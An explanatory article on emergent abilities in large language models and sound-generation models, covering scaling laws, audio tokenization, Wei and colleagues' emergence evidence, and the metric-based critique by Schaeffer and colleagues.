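# Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models and in Sound-Generation Models

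## What language models and sound models learn, and what "emergent" means

An emergent ability of an AI model is a skill that small versions of the model lack and larger versions have. The term comes from research on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2022, researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to be missing until models reached a certain size. Researchers have since argued about whether such skills appear abruptly. The same question arises for models that generate speech, music and other sound, because developers build many of them in nearly the same way, using different training data.

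### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

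Training starts from random parameters. The developers run text through the network, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjust every parameter to make that token a little more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about the world. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

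The loss measures how poor the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, and 4.61 for 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over many tokens, measured in nats. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

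A model trained to predict the next token can perform other tasks when they are phrased as unfinished text. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that introduces the Swahili translation of a phrase but stops just before it. The most likely continuation is the translation. In few-shot learning, the user also puts some worked examples into the prompt, such as three English words, each with its French equivalent, followed by a fourth English word on its own. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

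### What more scale buys

Scale means the size of the training effort, measured by the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, or the amount of computation, which for these models is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from such quantities. Kaplan's group found that the loss falls as a power law in each of them, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

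Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and proposed a formula with three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is a floor, the loss that remains even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the penalty for a finite model and the last one the penalty for finite training. The constants in the original paper turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from a published chart and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their own fit is $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Putting in three sizes of model, each with 20 training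 tokens per parameter, gives this:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 14% |

The last column is the geometric mean, $e^{-L}$. Each row takes a hundred times the computation of the row above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next lowers it by less than half as much, as the loss nears its floor of 1.82. The bottom row is an extrapolation well outside the range of models used for the fit. People use these formulas to extrapolate, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly describes a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a theorem.

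Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected fit, the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation is also close to 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why this ratio barely changes as computation grows. The best ratio varies with computation $C$ as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the exponent is nearly zero. With the constants above, a hundredfold increase in computation shifts the best ratio by only about a tenth.

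We can't use any of this to predict the size at which a model will be able to add three-digit numbers, because the loss is an average over every kind of token, and most tokens have nothing to do with arithmetic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that models generally get better at many tasks as their loss falls, but that scores on individual tasks change much less smoothly than the loss. The dispute about emergence is about this difference.

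### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 44,100 per second for each channel at CD quality, with no words to use as tokens. *Foundation Models for Music* (Ma, Øland and colleagues, 2024) surveys the systems built for music. The two dominant families are diffusion models and language models that work on tokens of sound.

Generating sound with a language model requires an audio tokenizer, also called a neural codec, which turns sound into tokens and back. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon et al., 2025) describes the standard design. An encoder cuts the recording into short frames, typically dozens per second, and summarises each frame as a vector (a list of numbers). A quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, the codebook, and keeps only the entry's position in the list as the token. A decoder uses the tokens to look up the entries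 and rebuild the waveform.

A single codebook matches a frame's vector only roughly, so many tokenizers use residual vector quantization, in which each additional codebook encodes the error left by the previous ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that a frame's vector is the single number 7.3.

1. The first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error (the "residual") of 2.3.
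2. The next codebook holds −2, 0 and 2. The nearest entry to 2.3 is 2, and the error shrinks to 0.3.
3. The last codebook holds −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The nearest entry to 0.3 is 0.4.

The frame becomes three tokens, one per codebook, and the decoder adds up the entries to get 5 + 2 + 0.4 = 7.4. *Shao* (2026), which builds a music generator on this scheme, writes this sum as $z \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} q_n$, where $z$ is the frame's vector and $q_n$ is the entry chosen at layer $n$. Eight codebooks with 1,024 entries each require only 8,192 stored vectors but can describe about $10^{24}$ different frames. However, each instant of sound now takes several tokens, with the early ones carrying the coarse shape and the late ones carrying fine corrections.

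Tokens made this way are called acoustic tokens. Developers train the codec to reproduce the recording, so the tokens have to preserve the voice, the timbre of the instruments and the noise of the room. According to *AudioCodecBench* (2025), developers usually get semantic tokens by quantizing the internal activity of a separate network that has learnt from unlabelled audio, often by predicting hidden parts of it. Semantic tokens mostly keep what someone said or played but lose much of the information about who said it and where.

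"Semantic" is a misleading name, at least for speech. According to Mousavi and Maimon's survey, semantic tokens are closer to phonetic units and typically carry no meaning in the linguist's sense. A model can therefore become very good at predicting them by learning which speech sounds tend to follow one another, without learning much about what sentences mean. The distinction between semantic and acoustic tokens is also blurry, since some acoustic tokenizers capture phonetic content and some newer tokenizers deliberately mix the two.

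Once the tokens exist, a network learns to predict the next sound token, and the decoder turns the predicted tokens into audio. The loss is defined as it is for text, but loss values for sound and text are not comparable because a sound token and a text token hold very different amounts of information.

### Generating sound by removing noise

A diffusion model works on a whole clip at once, rather than from left to right. The clip can be represented as a spectrogram, which charts how loud each frequency is at each moment, or as the compressed output of an encoder like the one above, left as continuous numbers with no codebook. The second approach is usually called latent diffusion.

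For training, the developers take a clean clip $x_0$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$, and blend the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The clip is almost clean when $a_t$ is close to 1 and almost all noise when $a_t$ is close to 0. The network receives the blend, the noise level and usually a text description of the clip, and estimates the noise. Its loss is the average squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and a description such as "slow piano in a large hall", subtracts a little of the estimated noise, and repeats this, often for dozens of steps, until a clip remains. A decoder or a similar network then converts the result into a waveform.

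A diffusion model's loss can fall smoothly with scale, as a language model's can, but it is a squared error rather than a measure of the probability given to the correct token. Listeners, or other models used in their place, have to judge the generated clip because, unlike a sum, it has no right answer to check it against.

### Where the word "emergent" comes from

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued in an essay called "More Is Different" that knowing the laws for a few particles does not let anyone work out how a very large number of them will behave. For example, the nitrogen atom in an ammonia molecule flips back and forth through the plane of its hydrogens about thirty billion times a second. A sugar molecule obeys the same quantum mechanics, but because it is bigger, it never turns itself inside out.

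Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, including gradual changes, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp ones.

That distinction did not last long. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted the definition, calling an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition does not require a sudden jump. As CSET remarks, a professional basketball player has abilities that the same person lacked at age five, but gained them gradually. But the charts Wei's group collected, on arithmetic, exam questions and other tasks, show scores that stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise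 well above chance, which the paper calls a phase transition. CSET reads the paper as excluding abilities that grow gradually, even though its definition allows them.

The paper also infers that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. This holds for extrapolating from test scores, because if every small model scores at chance, extending the line gives chance again. But another measurement on the small models might have predicted the jump, so Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, are right to ask what "cannot be predicted" means. "Larger" is also imprecise. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but took about the same computation to train. An ability that both models have therefore "emerges" at two very different sizes on a chart of parameters, but at about the same size on a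 chart of training computation. Wei's group concede this and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

Meanwhile, other researchers were using "emergent" to describe skills that nobody had trained the model to have. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four uses of the word in the literature, two of them direct opposites. The confusion persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold, then reports the objection that the suddenness may be a mirage.

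### Sudden, untrained, unpredicted

It helps to take the word apart into three claims, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

- An ability is *sudden* if its score stays near chance over a wide range of scale and then rises over a narrow one. Checking this takes a series of models that differ in scale and in little else.
- It is *untrained* if nobody designed a training task to teach it. Checking this takes knowledge of what the developers did and what was in the data.
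- It is *unpredicted* if nobody forecast it before the model existed. Checking this takes a forecast, or at least an honest attempt at one.

Adding numbers with a "scratchpad" is a skill that appears suddenly as models get larger, but researchers trained for it deliberately. Wei's group describe how researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrower task) to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. The scratchpad helped with eight-digit addition only in models above about 40 million parameters. Since the researchers were training for this skill, it can hardly have been a surprise, though nobody seems to have announced the threshold in advance. For three-digit addition, CSET reports that later researchers found that a score with partial credit for each digit rises smoothly and could be used to predict the jump in fully correct answers, though the jump was already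 known by then.

Chess is the reverse case, an untrained skill that involves neither a sudden jump nor a failure of foresight. ChatGPT can produce chess moves that look plausible but are often illegal, even if no developer set it a chess exercise. Rogers and Luccioni find this unsurprising, since the web is full of chess transcripts, and half-competent play is roughly what one would expect from a skill that improves gradually. They would object to calling the skill "untrained", because the model did see chess data in training. Their stronger point is that no one has shown that any ability of a language model lacks a basis in its training text, and that no method yet exists for showing it. "Untrained" here means only that no training task was aimed at the skill.

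Forecasters can fail to predict an ability even when it doesn't jump from one model size to the next. Steinhardt ran forecasting contests with real money at stake, and in 2021 the participants badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, according to CSET. Steady progress that is faster than people expect can cause such an error, and so can developers working hard on exactly the skill in question. The forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate, which suggests that whether an ability is predicted depends partly on the forecasters.

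People probably began to confuse these claims because the most famous early case seemed to satisfy all three. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do few-shot learning although its developers had not specifically trained it to, and according to an influential 2021 report quoted by Rogers and Luccioni, nobody had anticipated this. The improvement with size also looked steep. In Steinhardt's post, GPT-3's score on few-shot translation rises from 5 to 25, on a standard scale for translation quality, between 100 million and 400 million parameters. Anyone who generalises from this example will expect the three properties to occur together.

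Scientists who study complex systems would reject most of this vocabulary. In *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie finds that no one has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Krakauer's group want to reserve the word for cases where a network has formed new, simpler internal representations that account for its success at a task. This standard is more demanding and perhaps better, but applying it requires looking inside the network, and nearly all the evidence on language and sound models consists of scores and output samples. Such evidence can test only claims about suddenness, training and prediction.

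The question for models that generate speech, music and other audio is whether they gain abilities that their developers neither trained them for nor expected, and whether those abilities appear abruptly as the models grow. Some developers report that this has happened, while others have measured steady improvement that levels off.

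## The case that abilities appear suddenly as language models grow

Researchers who hold this view accept that a model's loss falls smoothly with scale, but they argue that particular skills seem to be missing from a series of smaller models and then appear in a larger one of the same design. Wei and colleagues made this case in 2022, mostly by collecting scores that other groups had already published.

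### Five families of models

The scores come from five model families, each built by one developer in several sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3 (eight sizes), Google's LaMDA (thirteen) and PaLM (three), and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla (four each). The smallest LaMDA has 2.1 million parameters and the largest PaLM has 540 billion. Wei's group charted each score against training computation, counted in FLOPs (single steps of arithmetic), on a logarithmic axis. Charts against parameters look much the same, because developers usually increase computation and parameters together. The group did not chart scores against training data, because many developers used the same amount for every size, as OpenAI did when it trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens.

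The arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. In word unscrambling, the model must recover a word from its shuffled letters. The Persian test is question answering in that language. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from history to law, on which guessing scores 25%. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows where each score rose above chance. The models for word unscrambling and Persian come from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a longer list that the lead author, Wei, published separately.

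| Test | First model above chance | Training FLOPs | Increase over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 1.9 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 14 times |
| Persian question answering | PaLM, 62 billion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 8 times |
| Word unscrambling | LaMDA, 137 billion | $5.5\times10^{23}$ | 5 times |
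| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 14 times |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher, 280 billion | $5.5\times10^{23}$ | 43 times |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla, 70 billion | $5.6\times10^{23}$ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | 9 times |

The last column limits what anyone can conclude about suddenness. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the MMLU score may have jumped at one point in that gap or climbed steadily across it. Three-digit arithmetic has the narrowest gap, but the score at the end of it is low. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for models below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the rise therefore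 happened somewhere in the fourteenfold gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Word in Context is the most persuasive single case. GPT-3 scored at chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, when the prompt held one solved example. Its developers suspected the design, in which the model only ever predicts what comes next, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much computation as GPT-3, did not manage the task either. The 540-billion version did. The people who knew GPT-3 best had looked at a flat line and blamed the architecture, when more scale was enough. (Their remedy might have worked too. Wei and colleagues show only that nobody needed it.)

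### Breakthroughs in BIG-bench

Several of these tests belong to BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, for which 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). One task is to name a film from a row of emoji. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that the simplest models produced nonsense about "a man who is a man who is a man", models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly named *Finding Nemo*. On about 5% of the tasks, the researchers found what they called breakthroughs, which are rapid jumps in performance at some threshold of scale. When they turned the emoji task into a multiple-choice quiz, performance improved more gradually.

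The organisers rated each task on two indicators, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, explain a similar score that later researchers applied to the same tasks. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one size to the next. If four models of increasing size get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, the median is 10, and the score is 85/10 = 8.5. If the same rise came in steps of 28, 29 and 28 points, the score would be about 3. A long flat stretch before the rise makes the median very small and the score very large. A weakness of the method is that a single freak result at the top also produces a very large score. The calculation also ignores the result that random guessing would give.

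Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye instead. Of 210 BIG-bench tasks, they classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions or larger models did worse. By this count 32% of tasks were emergent, compared with the organisers' 5%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since only PaLM beat chance on 42 of the 67 tasks. Judgement surely explains part of it too. Two of the researchers agreed on every task they labelled emergent, but they admit that "near-random" is subjective, and one appendix lists naming chemical elements as a smooth task while another lists it as emergent.

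The sorting did not show which skills will appear suddenly. Tasks about analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions had the highest share of emergent cases. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, although some of the first examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

Wei's group also checked whether the small models were improving in ways their scores didn't show. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they measured the LaMDA models' loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answers. The loss fell even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, which still scored near chance. Critics have since used findings like this one to argue that the jumps come from the scoring. On the three multiple-choice tasks, though, the loss fell because larger models made less extreme guesses. They stopped giving tiny probabilities to right and wrong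 answers alike, which lowers the loss without helping the model to choose. The right answers became clearly more probable than the wrong ones only past a certain scale, where the scores also rose.

### Prompting methods that need a large model

People who hold this view also call a method of using a model emergent if it has no effect or makes results worse until the model is large enough. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which each solved example in the prompt includes the working. Instead of giving just "11", an example explains that two cans of three tennis balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

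| Model | Parameters | Correct with answer-only examples | Correct with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (instruction-trained) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 (instruction-trained) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
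| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Two controls show that large models benefited from the reasoning steps themselves. When the examples led a model to print, before answering, a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it did about as well as when it answered directly. The same happened when the reasoning steps came after the answer.

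The paper puts the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, which oversimplifies the results. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K at 62 billion parameters. On the other four arithmetic benchmarks, it helped PaLM even at 8 billion, though by less than five points on each. LaMDA at 137 billion lost almost five points on one of them, a set of algebra questions. The method clearly hurts small models and helps large ones on GSM8K, but the pattern is less consistent on the other benchmarks. Wei, Wang and colleagues think that success with chains of thought probably involves several abilities, such as understanding the question, doing the arithmetic and staying on topic.

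Other methods showed a similar pattern. Training models on tasks phrased as instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made those with about 100 billion better. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without any solved examples, helped the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

### From flat curves to the next surprise

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues from these results that flat scores from small models give no warning of what a larger one will do. He adds that nobody specifies the abilities in advance, and that today's models may already have abilities no one has noticed, because nobody has tested every possible task. Since scaling has kept bringing new abilities, he argues, more scaling should bring more. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with about a thousandth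 of its computation, but Wei writes that other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half.

Some abilities may plausibly require a minimum model size. A problem that takes many sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers, and a model that answers factual questions from memory needs enough parameters to hold the facts. Wei and colleagues offer these as intuitions and say that compelling explanations are scarce.

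The final step of the argument is an induction from the 137 entries on Wei's list, which are weaker evidence than 137 independent results would be. BIG-bench and MMLU supply 118 of the entries. Of these, 44 are MMLU subjects in which Chinchilla beat chance at 70 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, so almost a third of the list rests on a single comparison between two models. Many entries may also reflect largely one ability that grows with scale, few-shot learning, in which a model learns from solved examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lu and others tested four model families on 22 tasks without such examples. The models scored close to random guessing on all but two tasks, one testing memory and the other grammar.

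Still, the forecast that more abilities would come was right. Wei's group named the 45 flat tasks as candidates for future emergence, including a set of Python programming challenges. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, scored 93.7% on a different test of code generation. It is harder to say whether scale caused the improvement, because developers had also changed their data and training methods.

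### Why surprise worried safety researchers

A few months before Wei's paper appeared, Ganguli and his colleagues at Anthropic argued that it is dangerous for loss to fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. A company can calculate what a lower loss will cost and expect a generally better model, which makes large investments look safe. But it can't predict which specific abilities the model will have. Ganguli and his colleagues compare this to weather, since a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a given day.

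Developers would like to look for dangerous behaviour in small, cheap models before they train a big one, but if a harmful ability is absent from the small models, even careful tests won't find it. Testing the finished model only partly solves the problem, because people can type anything into it and testers can try only a sample. For example, one company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game called AI Dungeon, and players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject.

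Ganguli's group demonstrated the point by having language models predict whether a person under arrest would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which include risk scores from a commercial program called COMPAS. The largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate of white defendants when the prompt mentioned race, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The group warns that the records themselves contain errors and biases.

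Nobody had trained the models to make such predictions, but accuracy rose with size rather than jumping, and the bias increased smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore evidence for untrained and unnoticed abilities more than for sudden ones, and this part of the safety argument would hold even if every apparent jump were an illusion. The part about small models does depend on the jumps being real, or at least on nobody having a better early sign than test scores. One of the group's three published examples of abruptness is also weak, since Google's program-writing models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% as their size doubled. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, jumps occur "in only a minority of tasks" but are not especially rare. They asked for systematic research into how often jumps happen and whether anything signals them in advance.

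### Thresholds that moved

Wei and colleagues found that the scale at which an ability appears differs between models, and they never claimed that an ability needs a fixed number of parameters. GPT-3 rose above zero on the BIG-bench arithmetic test at about $2\times10^{22}$ training FLOPs, while LaMDA did so at about $10^{23}$. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, although this PaLM model took less computation to train than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into single digits. They could not separate these causes because retraining such a model once for each difference would cost too much.

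Training methods also changed the model size at which abilities appeared. The first team to train models on instructions saw a benefit only in models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then added training on human ratings, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger ones. Wei's group also accept that some abilities may never appear if the task is too far from anything in the training data, and that others may appear but stop improving at a mediocre level.

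The scores in this section are out of date. PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K was a record in 2022, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet has since reached 96.4%, according to Berti and colleagues. A model can't do that well on word problems without getting the sums right, so arithmetic that once appeared only above a certain scale is now routine. Published results for recent models on word unscrambling, Persian question answering and Word in Context are harder to find.

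The model size at which an ability appears can fall sharply, as it did on the MMLU benchmark. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure is too high, since Chinchilla passed 67% that year with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the size still fell about eighteenfold in two years.

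## The case that sudden jumps come from the way abilities are scored

A model's score can jump even when the model improves steadily, if the scoring gives no credit for nearly right answers. In the 2023 Stanford University paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that large models can do things small ones can't, but deny that the change is abrupt or unpredictable. They attribute the apparent jumps mainly to the choice of metric and, to a lesser degree, to tests with too few questions.

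### How steady improvement turns into a jump

Take a question whose answer is five tokens long, and suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance of getting all five right is $p \times p \times p \times p \times p$, or $p^5$. For an answer of $L$ tokens it is $p^L$. Exact match is a pass/fail metric that counts only perfect answers, so $p^L$ is also the model's expected score. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, which comes to about $L(1-p)$. For five tokens:

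| Probability of getting each token right | Expected exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Between the first two rows, the model's per-token accuracy more than doubles, but its exact-match score hardly changes. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the exact-match score climbs from 3% to 59%. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the rise in per-token accuracy throughout the table. The same arithmetic applies to a spoken answer that a program marks only as right or wrong.

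To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, written $\ell$ here, falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, $p = e^{-\ell}$, and the exact-match score is

$$p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)} = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}\right)$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument needs no more than a loss that falls smoothly.

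In this formula, a longer answer shifts the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis, because multiplying the loss by $L$ has the same effect as replacing $c$ with $c\,L^{1/a}$. If $a$ is 0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach a given score on five-token answers as on one-token answers. Length therefore explains why scores stay near zero for so long, while the steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss falls. Miranda notes in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that accuracy is an exponential function of the loss even for a single token, so some sharpness is present even without longer answers.

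### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

The Stanford group tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family that anyone could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the group scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

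"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested models on more questions. A model that gets each token right with probability $p = 0.2$ gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,125 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. With larger tests, every model in the family scored above chance, even under exact match, so a small model's score of zero can mean that the test had too few questions. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies for an answer of $L$ tokens.

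Berti and colleagues object that edit distance ignores the size of a numerical error. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10,000, then 9,999 is off by one but has no digit in common with it. This makes edit distance a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but the Stanford group uses it only to check whether digit accuracy improves gradually. A better complaint is that the group plotted the larger tests on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. Berti and colleagues reasonably call that rise a large jump.

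Having only four models is also a problem. A line through four rising points will often look smooth whatever happens between them, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

The formula leaves much of GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition unexplained. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer is three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right rose from 43% to 93%, and the loss per digit fell to about an eleventh of its earlier value. Over the same range, the fit by Kaplan's group predicts that the average loss on ordinary text falls by less than a fifth. Partial credit would have shown some progress in the small models, but accuracy on each digit still improved very quickly, and no one could have predicted that from the general scaling law.

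### Which BIG-bench scores show jumps

For other model families, the group had to work from published results, because the models and most of their outputs were private. They reasoned that if the abilities themselves appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In the list of emergent tasks that Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option.

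The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause. The paper's better evidence is that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the other scores usually show no jump. The count of five metrics also depends on a strict cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper counted only cases with an emergence score above 100, while they would consider any above 20. Their worked example includes a model family that leaps from 20% to 90% at its largest size, and even that family would miss both cutoffs.

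Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, a few jumps could arise by chance. Multiplying these numbers gives 88,000 combinations, not the million or so in the paper, and not every task uses every metric. The warning still applies when people compile a list of jumps by looking through many charts.

Multiple choice needs a different explanation from $p^L$, because the answer is a single choice. Suppose a question has two options, and models of increasing size give the right one a probability of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right option, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.16. The group rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results this way, and the jumps disappeared.

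This part of the case is weaker than the part about arithmetic. A benchmark averages over many questions, and if they cross the halfway mark at different model sizes, the average grade will rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same size, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why they would. The Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve when a model has learnt nothing about the answers. With two options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random averages 0.5, while a model that always gives both even odds gets 0.25. Wei and colleagues had found that LaMDA's loss on such tasks fell for much the same reason. The rescoring covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump to begin with.

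### Jumps made on purpose

Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so the group tried to create some by changing only the score.

- They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The group then counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.
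- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but a score that required a whole set of characters to be right showed a jump.
- They did the same with an older type of image network and handwritten digits, asking for up to five correct digits out of five. The jump was especially clear when they tested only a few model sizes.

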